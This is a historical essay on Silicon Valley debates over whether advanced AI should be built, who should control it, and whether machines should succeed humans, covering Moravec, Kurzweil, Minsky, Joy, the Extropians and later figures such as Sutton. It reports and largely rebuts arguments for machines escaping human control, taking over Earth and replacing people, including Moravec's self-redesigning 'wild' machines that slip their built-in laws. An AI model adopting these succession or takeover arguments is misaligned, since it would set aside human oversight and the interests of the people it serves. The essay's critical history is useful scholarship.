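# Early Silicon Valley debates over whether advanced AI should be built and who should control it

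## People, terms and dates

From the late 1980s to about 2018, technologists in and around Silicon Valley, the computer-industry district south of San Francisco, argued over whether anyone should build machines that might one day think better than people, who should control them, and whether it would matter if the machines replaced humanity. At first they argued in small magazines, on email lists and at hotel conferences. By the end of the period, some of them ran companies that were trying to build the machines and were staking large sums on their answers.

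Whether advanced AI should be built and who should control it are separate questions. Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist, set out in 2010 to build a machine that could do anything the brain could do. Metz, Weise and colleagues reported in *Ego, fear and money* (New York Times, 2023) that he always told employees of his company, DeepMind, that it would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep the technology from becoming dangerous. So he wanted to build the machine but did not want a large corporation to own it. Google acquired DeepMind in 2014.

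The answers affect one another, though. Someone who would welcome machines as humanity's successors has less reason to care whether people stay in charge. People who think the machines are coming regardless will see little point in debating whether to build them, and will want to talk about control.

### Who took part, and from where

Three of the men whose ideas started the debate worked in the eastern United States. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, presented intelligent machines as humanity's natural heirs in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Marvin Minsky had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur in Massachusetts, wrote popular forecasts of the coming century.

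Bill Joy co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and remained its chief scientist until 2003, according to Edge's biographical note *Bill Joy*. In 2000 he became the best-known advocate of leaving some technologies undeveloped.

The Extropians were a Californian movement led by Max More, who was British. They were transhumanists, people who hope to overcome ageing and other limits of human biology through technology, and they named themselves for the opposite of entropy. More studied at Oxford, then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. According to The Observer (1995), he and Tom Morrow began to develop the movement's ideas there. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay, reports that their magazine, *Extropy*, started in 1988 with 50 copies. An email list followed in 1991. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who took part in these circles, dates the Extropy Institute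 to 1992 in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who posted his early plans to the Extropians' list, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In its own history, MIRI says it was founded to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, it had shifted most of its research to making such AI safe. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it began near Atlanta and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005.

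The investor Peter Thiel, who lived in San Francisco, gave money to the Singularity Institute and then to DeepMind in London. Google, whose co-founder Larry Page favoured pressing ahead with AI, bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI opened in San Francisco at the end of 2015. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for start-ups, and Elon Musk, who headed the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla.

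### What tied them to Silicon Valley

This report includes Pittsburgh, Aspen and London because money, employers, conferences and email connected them to Silicon Valley. Thiel and his venture firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, in DeepMind, and Metz and colleagues call him its first major investor. Over the winter of 2005–06, he had matched other people's donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000.

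Silicon Valley employers did not need their people to live there. Joy worked for Sun from Aspen, Colorado. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that he had tired of the valley's traffic jams and Sun's endless meetings, and that he chose Aspen after methodically searching Western ski resorts for one with low precipitation, a small population and good bookstores. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, auctioned himself and two graduate students to technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million.

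The conferences drew people from further away. The Extropians held their first one at a Sheraton in Sunnyvale in the spring of 1994. Whitaker (1994), in *PARTY*, invited Extropians, "cypherpunks" (programmers who promoted encryption as a defence of privacy) and other fellow travellers to a house in Cupertino the night before. About 150 people came to the fifth conference, in San Jose in June 2001. According to Reason's *Live from Extro-5* (2001), Kurzweil gave the opening speech, Anders Sandberg of a Swedish think tank sat on a panel about making superhuman AI friendly, and Joy's warnings were much on the speakers' minds. Joy (2000), in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his unease to the day in 1998 when he met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar, after both had spoken at a conference called Telecosm.

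Between conferences, the Extropians used an email list. By November 1997 it had local offshoots for Los Angeles, the Bay Area, the East Coast, Canada and Europe, which the Extropy Institute's *New Mission Statement and Information* invited readers to join. The post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years. It also repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, including Minsky, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though this does not show how much each of them wrote. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog and ran the Singularity Institute from 2011, credits the email list with many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public.

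### Four terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A program that only plays chess, however well, does not qualify. The term came late to the debate. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he was editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI" and asked friends for a less controversial title. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned afterwards that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in 1997. Kurzweil's term for much the same thing was "strong AI".

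*Superintelligence* means an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The usual definition comes from Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not single intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, which matters to anyone asking whether machines could be worthy replacements for people. Bostrom posted nearly the same wording to the Extropians' list in August 1998, in Bostrom (1998), *FAQ*.

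*Recursive self-improvement* is the process by which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described the fast version, in which a "seed AI" redesigns itself many times and reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours.

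A fast intelligence explosion requires each redesign to take less time than the one before, which Good's premises do not establish. If the first redesign takes a year and every later one takes half as long as its predecessor, the times add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years. In that idealised case, the machine can finish any number of redesigns within two years. But the problems may get harder as fast as the designer gets cleverer, in which case every redesign takes a year and there is no explosion.

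The *singularity* is a predicted point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to foresee its results. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the influential statement of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four ways to get there: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network could "wake up", people could merge closely with their machines, or biologists could improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

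By the 2001 conference the Extropians had split over how fast AI would advance. Some expected a "hard take-off", in which one independent computer improves itself and leaves everybody behind in a very short time. Others expected a "soft" one, in which superhuman intelligence grows out of many systems that people develop to enhance themselves. The difference affects who should control AI, because a hard take-off might give the machine's owner power over everyone else, while any single owner would matter less in a soft one.

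### What AI could do at the time

For most of this period nobody had a machine to test these claims on. In 1988 the chess computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament game, while commercial AI mostly meant "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules to one narrow job. Experts disagreed about how far the hardware had to go. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants thought hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines might have been short by a factor of ten billion.

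By Bostrom's account, shortly before 2000 the best-known attempt to give a computer common sense, CYC, still depended on facts that staff had typed in for over a decade. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, worked well only up to a few thousand units. His case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033 therefore began with hardware. He multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec, extrapolating from the retina, had estimated only 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹², too slow by a factor of about 70 on Moravec's estimate and 70,000 on Bostrom's. Assuming that computer speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected computers to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and his own between 2015 and 2024.

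Bostrom could use such calculations to estimate when a computer might be fast enough, but he had to guess what program to run on it. He thought backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, scaled badly and was unlike anything the brain does, so he looked to brain research for something better. But backpropagation turned out to be the method that worked. In 2012 Hinton and his two students used it to train a network that recognised everyday things such as flowers, dogs and cars with an accuracy that surprised other scientists.

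By 2015 a DeepMind system had learned to play Atari video games such as Breakout and Space Invaders, but most researchers still thought AI would need another ten years to master the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016), Hassabis described DeepMind as an "Apollo program" for AI.

In late 2026, AI systems often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People who argued about superintelligence in 1988 or 2000 had only analogies and hardware trends as evidence.

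### Dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec publishes *Mind Children* | lukeprog |
| August/September 1988 | More and Morrow bring out the first issue of *Extropy* | *The Extropian Creed* |
| 1991 | The Extropians' email list opens | lukeprog |
| March 1993 | Vinge presents his paper on the singularity | Vinge |
| 30 April 1994 | The first Extropian conference opens in Sunnyvale | Whitaker |
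| April 2000 | *Wired* prints Joy's essay against developing some technologies | Joy |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute | Timelines |
| 13 May 2006 | The first Singularity Summit, the institute's public conference, meets at Stanford | Timelines |
| 2010 | Hassabis and two colleagues found DeepMind | Metz and colleagues |
| 2014 | DeepMind joins Google | University of Oxford |
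| July 2015 | Page and Musk quarrel over AI at a party in Napa Valley | Metz and colleagues |
| Late 2015 | Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI | Metz and colleagues |
| February 2018 | Musk tells OpenAI's staff that he is leaving | Metz and colleagues |

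## The argument that machines should succeed humans

Moravec's *Mind Children* made an early book-length case for *succession*, the replacement of humans by machines as the dominant intelligent beings. In the book, Moravec foresees a world in which the human race has gone, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He reasoned from evolution. People inherit genes, but also a growing stock of knowledge held in brains, libraries and computers. Until now this knowledge has depended on living people to maintain it and add to it. Once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, it can pass from one generation of machines to the next without us, and human DNA will have lost the evolutionary competition to machines.

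Moravec looked forward to machines succeeding humans. Moravec (1993), *The Age of Robots*, suggests that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor". The Extropians printed the paper in the proceedings of their first conference, as Moravec (1994), *The Age of Robots*. Others were appalled. According to Platt, in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Vinge said Moravec put the other technological optimists to shame, and added that he meant it as praise.

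### From forecast to recommendation

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the synopsis of his later book *Robot*, Moravec considered intelligent machines inevitable in the near term, barring cataclysms. He argued that every technical step would benefit whoever makes, sells or uses the result, so somebody would always take the next one. He went further in a panel discussion with Joy and Kurzweil, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. There he put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", because a company that makes one process slightly better grows at another company's expense, and because the technologies need no special materials or large plants.

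Moravec was less sure when machines would reach humanlike performance. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalls thinking in 1978, while finishing a thesis at Stanford, that a crash programme might achieve it in as little as ten years. In 1988 he expected it in forty years, on a $10,000 computer. In 1998 he still expected it in forty years, but on a $1,000 computer, so his predicted date had moved from about 2028 to about 2038.

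Moravec's claim that succession is inevitable is hard to reconcile with the rest of his scheme. He also expected voters to tax the robot companies and to have corporate law written into the companies' software. Voters with that much power could presumably forbid some of what the companies build. Finding every small laboratory may be harder than taxing large firms, but his scheme also relies on law-abiding companies to detect and suppress rogue ones. If that policing works, succession is at least partly a choice, and if it fails, his plan for supporting people in the meantime is also at risk.

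Even if the forecast is right, it does not follow that anyone should welcome succession or help it along. Everyone will eventually die, but that is not an argument against medicine. Moravec also wanted people to give the machines every advantage and "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". To justify that advice, he needed a claim about what is good as well as a forecast. Advocates of succession have offered four such claims: that the machines will be our children, that the better mind deserves to win, that people can become the machines, and that a universe full of intelligence is better than an empty one. The same writer often uses several of them, sometimes on the same page.

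### Machines as children

Moravec's own answer was the family. It can be set out like this:

1. Parents should want their children to flourish and even to outdo them, and should not regard it as a disaster when the children take over.
2. Intelligent machines will be humanity's children, because people will build them, teach them and pass on their own goals and values.

Conclusion: people should help the machines flourish and accept that they will take over.

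Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, predicted machines that "will grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". He told Platt that the machines would not mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, adopted Moravec's phrase "mind-children" and answered the title's question with yes, "but they will be our children".

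Building a machine is not enough to make it a child rather than a rival, since people also build missiles. The second premise depends on shared goals and values, and Moravec's own predictions weaken it. He distinguished "tame" machines, which people design to look after them, from "wild" ones beyond human control, and wrote that the future belongs to the wild ones.

In Moravec's account, the wild machines originate with robot companies that move their riskiest research into space, where energy is plentiful and they can avoid taxes. Some of the parent companies fail, but their space divisions keep operating. These "Exes", as he calls them, go on redesigning themselves, and the laws that people built into them matter less and less. Former humans who have converted themselves into machines join them, and selection then determines which designs last.

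Moravec expected most Exes to stay decent. Beings who live for ever and remember billions of acquaintances have good reason to guard their reputations, because nobody will trade with a cheat. But that incentive protects only those who have something to trade. He also wrote that an Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours is likely to be eaten, its materials and useful thoughts put to another's purposes. He thought this may be a routine fate for humans who stay too long on Earth, which makes it hard to see the machines that would eat them as anybody's children.

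Joy rejected the second premise because he thought a robot's existence would be so unlike a human's that robots would in no sense be our children.

The first premise also has a problem. Parents make way for their children because they grow old, which the children do not cause. They also leave behind people who can have children of their own, whereas machine succession would displace those children and all their potential descendants. Parents can be delighted that their children surpass them without agreeing to be displaced while they are still alive.

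Moravec replied to this last worry that people could create tame superintelligences to care for them "for a while", as some children care for elderly parents. But he also suggested that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or as pets, according to *Robots* (1999), a summary of his book in The Futurist.

### Letting the better mind win

Moravec's best-known example, which Joy quotes from *Robot*, is about competition. In Moravec's account, sea separated North and South America ten million years ago, and South America was full of marsupials, mammals that carry their young in pouches, including equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama rose, northern placental mammals, which had slightly more effective metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing, moved south and eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

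Robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, without any violence. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, incidentally driving up their prices. Suppose a hectare grows food worth $1,000 a year, and a robot company could earn $10,000 a year by covering it with solar panels. The company can outbid the farmer. If that happens to enough hectares, people who have only their labour to sell cannot afford to eat, because robots work better for less.

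The example oversimplifies natural history. Opossums and armadillos spread north from South America and still live in North America. A more important difference, which Moravec himself pointed out, is that markets are not completely free. He thought governments could use taxes to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

Moravec had worked out the details in 1993. He argued that once robots did nearly all the work, money would accumulate in the robot industries, because robots are not consumers, and people who lived by selling services to one another would run out of customers. He considered a proposal by James Albus, a US government automation expert, to give every citizen shares in trusts that own the automated industries. He also suggested taxing the companies and distributing the money through social security, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Robots would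 not be able to vote. Each company's software would contain something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, including antitrust rules and a duty to suppress outlaw companies.

When Platt objected that this meant a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said everything would depend on how people built it. He did not expect it to last in any case, because the machines in space would develop faster than the ones on Earth and eventually want the planet. He said the takeover would be "swift and painless".

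The marsupials had no government, so they are evidence about what happens to a species that cannot tax its competitors. Biology does not settle how long people could hold out, which depends on whether the taxing and policing works and whether countries undercut one another's taxes to attract the companies, a danger that Moravec noticed.

Moravec used the example to predict, but other people treat the contest as a test of worth:

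1. If minds compete freely, the more capable ones will win.
2. A more capable mind is worth more than a less capable one.
3. It is wrong to hold back what is worth more in order to protect what is worth less.

Conclusion: people should not restrain the machines.

In October 2025, the author David Price described this view in a *Wall Street Journal* essay. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the essay at length, including Price's judgement that the view is a version of "might makes right."

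A good reply had existed since the 1980s. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, imagined tiny self-copying machines that outcompete real bacteria and reduce all life to dust within days. In a passage that Joy quoted, Drexler wrote that such things might be superior in an evolutionary sense, but "this need not make them valuable". In the second premise, "capable" means good at getting resources, but it also serves as a measure of worth. The dust-making machines are very good at getting resources, so by that measure they would be worth a great deal.

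A defender can answer that superintelligences would be different, because they might understand more than we do and have richer experiences. Moravec expected competition in space to eliminate everything except thought, until almost everything that happened was meaningful. But then the machines would be valuable because of this richness, not because they won. Somebody would have to check that the winners have it, since competition rewards machines for acquiring matter and energy whether or not they feel anything.

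The argument, taken literally, would also justify keeping the machines under control, because people would have won if they built a working off switch.

### Becoming the machine

Kurzweil avoided the contest by putting people on both sides of it. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), predicts that before the end of the twenty-first century human beings will no longer be the most capable entities on the planet, and then takes it back, because it depends on how one defines "human". By 2099 he expects no clear distinction between people and computers, and far more humans running as software than humans who still think with nerve cells. Minsky saw no sense in talking about "us" and "them" either, and his article gives the steps:

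1. A person survives when surgeons replace a worn-out part, such as a heart, with an artificial one that does the same job.
2. The brain consists of parts too, and what matters about each is the job it does.
3. So a person could survive the replacement of the whole brain, and would gain a longer life and greater wisdom.

Conclusion: people should welcome the change, since they will not lose their place to the machines but become them.

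Minsky knew that a brain transplant would not work, because the patient would lose the knowledge that makes up their identity. The new parts would have to reproduce the old connections. He thought this was less difficult than it sounds, because biological systems tolerate much variation in their components, so a copy needs only the functions that affect other parts. A million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, could produce a trillion parts in about 17 minutes.

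He also thought that people remember surprisingly little. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments on memory and found that nobody took in more than about 2 bits a second for long. A person who kept up that rate for twelve hours a day would take in about 3 billion bits in a hundred years, less than a compact disc holds.

As a schoolboy, Moravec asked his classmates to imagine replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that did the same work, and to say at which replacement the humanness disappeared. No single replacement seems to be the fatal one, which is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks the person dies along the way. But it does not prove that the person at the end is the same one who was there at the start. Removing enough grains from a heap of sand destroys the heap, even though nobody can name the grain whose removal does it.

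Scanning a brain makes the problem plainer. Kurzweil imagines copying a reader's brain into his personal computer, where he would then have "a little you or at least someone very much like you". The qualification matters because the original reader would still exist, and if she were then killed, the copy's survival would be little comfort to her. If her neurons were replaced slowly instead, there would never be two candidates, so the question of whether the copy is her would not arise in that form. But the finished machine could be the same in every detail as the one in Kurzweil's computer, so it is not obvious why slow replacement would save her life if copying would not. People who think a person is a pattern, as Moravec did, will say that both methods save the person, but they then have to explain what happens when there are two.

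The machines might also not be conscious. When Joy ran into Kurzweil in the hotel bar, the philosopher John Searle was there too, insisting that robots could not be conscious. Minsky dismissed such claims and thought every supposed proof of them assumed a magical spark that nobody could detect. Kurzweil, more careful, thought no experiment could settle whether another being is conscious, and predicted only that machines would say they were and that we would believe them. That might be enough for deciding how to treat a machine, but it is weaker support for someone about to replace their living brain with one.

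Even if merging works, it saves only those who merge. In Kurzweil's 2099, humans without implants cannot meaningfully take part in conversations with those who have them. Moravec would have let people convert themselves into machines without limit, but only if they gave up their legal standing as humans and left Earth. They would receive a severance payment to set up a homestead in space. For those who stayed behind, he hoped that superintelligences would one day reconstruct past people in simulation. Such a reconstruction raises the copying problem again, and by then the original person would be long dead.

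It is not clear that many people want to merge with machines. When Minsky polled several audiences, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. These polls were informal and about lifespan rather than merging, and his scientist friends disagreed, but he found the result worrying. Danny Hillis, co-founder of Thinking Machines, assured Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He may well have been right, but people can get used to changes they would not have chosen.

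### A duty to the universe

The grandest version drops the question of what is good for people. *Ray Kurzweil on the purpose of life* (2003) quotes him as expecting us to saturate the matter and energy around us with intelligence, which he was inclined to call "an end in itself". The universe would eventually wake up. Moravec ended *Robot* with a "Mind Fire" that burns across the universe. Roughly:

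1. Most of the universe is lifeless, and it would be far better full of intelligence.
2. Human bodies are too fragile and human minds too slow to fill it, while machines could.
3. Whoever can bring about something far better has a duty to do so, or at least not to stand in the way.

Conclusion: people should build successors and let them spread.

Minsky also wrote that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died during evolution, and that our job is to see that this work does not end in "meaningless waste". But those creatures were trying to eat and breed, not working towards us or anything else, so it would not wrong them if their distant relatives never reached the stars.

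Moravec also gave more practical reasons. He argued that biological humans will sooner or later face an asteroid, an unstable sun or an incurable disease that they cannot deal with. Boredom was another reason, and he asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". The threat of an asteroid is a good reason to have some minds that can live elsewhere, but not a reason for the people on Earth to make way for them.

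Throughout, the argument fails to show that spreading intelligence requires humans to give up their place. Space is large, and Moravec himself proposed keeping Earth for those who wanted to stay human while machines took the rest, so minds could fill the universe without anyone stepping aside. A duty to spread intelligence would require people to step aside only if they were preventing that spread, and supporters of succession would then have to show that the small amount of matter people use would do much more good if machines had it.

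In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, a 2025 article on Price's essay, Landymore argues that advocates contradict themselves by calling humanity expendable while giving intelligent beings a special role in the cosmos. These views don't quite conflict, since one can value intelligence without caring which species has it. But he is right that advocates simply assume this role is important. Someone also has to be there to enjoy the result, and a galaxy of unconscious computers could enjoy it no more than the rocks it replaced.

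Moravec had told Platt that people who disliked progress would get used to it. Hugo de Garis, who had tried to build artificial brains in Japan and Belgium, thought that some of them would resist violently. *The Artilect War* (2005) divides humanity into Cosmists, who regard building godlike machines as a kind of destiny, and Terrans, who would fight to prevent it because the machines might exterminate people. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, but he expected the dispute to end in a war that would kill billions.

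### Who argues for it now

Price called today's advocates the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". He counted Larry Page among them, based on remarks that the physicist Max Tegmark reported. His most distinguished example was Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn from reward. Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in March 2025.

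Sutton had already argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think it inevitable: nobody is in a position to decide for all of humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and in time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Like Moravec's forecast, these reasons concern what will happen, and Sutton allowed that the outcome could be good or bad.

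Sutton also used the family to argue that machines should succeed humans. He asked whether Price would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would not, but they do lock the medicine cabinet, and society has police for when the child grows up. A human child also has human feelings and about the same strength as everybody else, and nobody can promise that a machine will. Asked about machines that wiped out humanity, Sutton said there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if people really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". He kept the condition in the cosmic argument and did not say that people are in fact holding the universe back.

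Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an internet movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos. The founders argued that physics favours systems that capture and use ever more energy, that civilisation does this through markets and technology, and that people should speed them up. They said they had no special loyalty to biological life. Many supporters want less regulation of AI but don't want machines to replace humans. The founding argument combines the competition and cosmic versions of the case for succession, and it repeats an old mistake, because even if physics does favour growth, that gives people no reason to serve it.

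Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, says the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1993. Landymore reports that Faggella told Price, with an expletive, that opposable thumbs will not be the eternal home of all moral value. Faggella's position is more demanding than Moravec's because a machine could fail to be "worthy", and in his essays he asks for one that is conscious and keeps developing new powers. Anyone who accepts that standard has a reason to delay succession until there is a way to tell whether a machine meets it, which might take a long time given Kurzweil's doubts about testing for consciousness.

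It is unclear how many AI researchers hold this view. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price that they are few but very influential. He based this on conversations at conferences, dinners and parties, where it is hard to tell whether people are sincere or trying to provoke. Large surveys of AI researchers do not help much. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported asking 2,778 researchers how likely various long-run outcomes were. The median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. The questionnaire gave human extinction as its example of such an outcome, so researchers who would have welcomed extinction had no way to say so.

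## Bill Joy's case for not building it

Bill Joy believed most of what Moravec and Kurzweil predicted, and it frightened him. After he and Kurzweil met in the hotel bar, Kurzweil gave him part of the still unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage especially troubled him. It imagines machines that do everything better than people and describes two possible outcomes. People might let the machines make more and more decisions until society became too complicated to run without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". Or a small elite might keep control of the machines and have no further use for everyone else.

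Joy learned only when he turned the page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. If it is right, machines could displace people without seizing power or anyone deciding to hand it over, and keeping the machines under human control might not help most people.

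In *Wired*, Joy argued that people should leave the most dangerous technologies undeveloped, which he called *relinquishment*. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) and robotics to produce things that copy themselves. Small groups would be able to make them with little more than knowledge, while companies competed to develop them for profit. He predicted that computers would be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. He argued for relinquishment because he thought people could neither flee these dangers nor build a shield against them.

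Joy's proposal was an odd one for the chief scientist of a computer company, but Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive, did not disown him. In a letter that *Wired* printed about the essay, McNealy wrote that, given Joy's record of predictions, perhaps everyone should think harder about the issues. Other readers attacked almost every step of Joy's argument.

### Things that copy themselves

Joy wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but one robot can become many. Anything that copied itself every hour would number about 16.8 million (2²⁴) after a day. In genetics he feared a "white plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. In nanotechnology he feared "gray goo", the nickname for Drexler's dust-making machines. He also thought it was only a small step from one intelligent robot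 to a species of them.

John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) that nothing copies itself unaided. They gave the example of an Australasian seaweed that had escaped from aquariums and was spreading over the sea floor off France and California. It spread because it had found a suitable place with no predators, and because the seaweeds it displaced, unlike people, could not organise against it. They argued that artificial replicators would be much feebler than seaweed at first, and would depend on special surroundings that their makers control.

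Brown and Duguid also recalled Thomas Malthus, who in 1798 expected population to double every 25 years while the food supply grew only by a fixed amount. By 2000 that would have meant 256 times as many people (eight doublings) with nine times as much food. In fact, population grew about sixfold and farming kept up. They added that Malthus's mistake did harm by helping to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

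This is a good reply to gray goo but a weaker one to a plague, because the suitable surroundings for a plague are human bodies. Brown and Duguid pointed out that a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, but a new virus might kill a great many people before it died out.

Neither side paid much attention to how AI would multiply. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and regarded runaway copying there as a nuisance, which at worst "disables a machine or takes down a network". He worried more about robots with bodies. But most AI turned out to be software, which is far easier to copy than a robot and runs on computers, which are nearly everywhere.

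### Knowledge and profit

Joy thought the twentieth century offered little reassurance because its weapons of mass destruction had been harder to build. A country needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build a nuclear weapon, and chemical and biological weapons programmes usually took large-scale work. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither large plants nor rare materials. He feared that what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" would give extreme individuals the power that only states had held.

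Governments had also developed the old weapons in their own laboratories and could keep them there, while companies were developing the new technologies for customers. Joy thought competition would keep the work going even if nobody wanted the outcome, and he cited the atomic bomb as a warning. The physicists at Los Alamos had started because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Before the first test, they worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million.

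Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, drew a different lesson from nuclear energy. In the 1950s, enthusiasts promised a small reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then greatly slowed the industry. In their longer reply, Brown and Duguid wrote that experts in 1974 were predicting some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 existed by then. They thought profit could also slow a technology. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million by licensing StarLink, a genetically modified maize, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up in other crops.

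Critics accused Joy of tunnel vision because he projected a technology's development without considering how people would react to it. This is a fair criticism of forecasting. But protesters could stop nuclear reactors because reactors are enormous and stay in one place, whereas Joy argued that the new dangers would come from laboratories the public had never heard of and so could not picket.

Joy expected that individuals or small groups could use dangerous technologies without large facilities. For advanced AI, he was wrong, at least at first. Companies have needed vast and expensive data centres to train the most capable systems, so a government that wanted to control the training would have few sites to inspect. Individuals become important later, once a company publishes a trained model that anyone with suitable computers can run.

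### A million times the computing power

Until 1999, Joy expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules act as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that the trend could last another thirty years. If their power doubled every eighteen months, computers would become about a million times as powerful in that time, which he thought enough to carry out "the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

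Jaron Lanier (2000), who answered Joy by name, did not dispute the progress in hardware but objected in *One Half a Manifesto* that software had hardly improved. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new one, though far faster in every respect, had to run overnight. One cause is that for many problems the work grows faster than the amount of data. If it grows with the square, a hundred times as much data takes ten thousand times as much work. Another cause is what he called brittleness. Programs tend to fail completely when something is slightly wrong, and big programs contain layers of old code that nobody dares to change.

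Somebody would have to write the first program that could improve itself, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. He also didn't expect computers to evolve one, because in every case he knew of, things that change quickly can change only a little. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to become owls. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots, and predicted "a planet of helpdesks" where nearly everyone would work to keep the computers running.

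Joy agreed with Lanier that software was bad. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, with less success than he wanted, and this was one reason he expected intelligent robots to turn out worse than their admirers imagined. But while Lanier thought bad software would keep the dangerous machines from being built, Joy thought they would be built anyway and be full of faults. Lanier's conclusion needs a stronger premise than bad software, because a program can be too unreliable to trust and still be capable enough to do damage.

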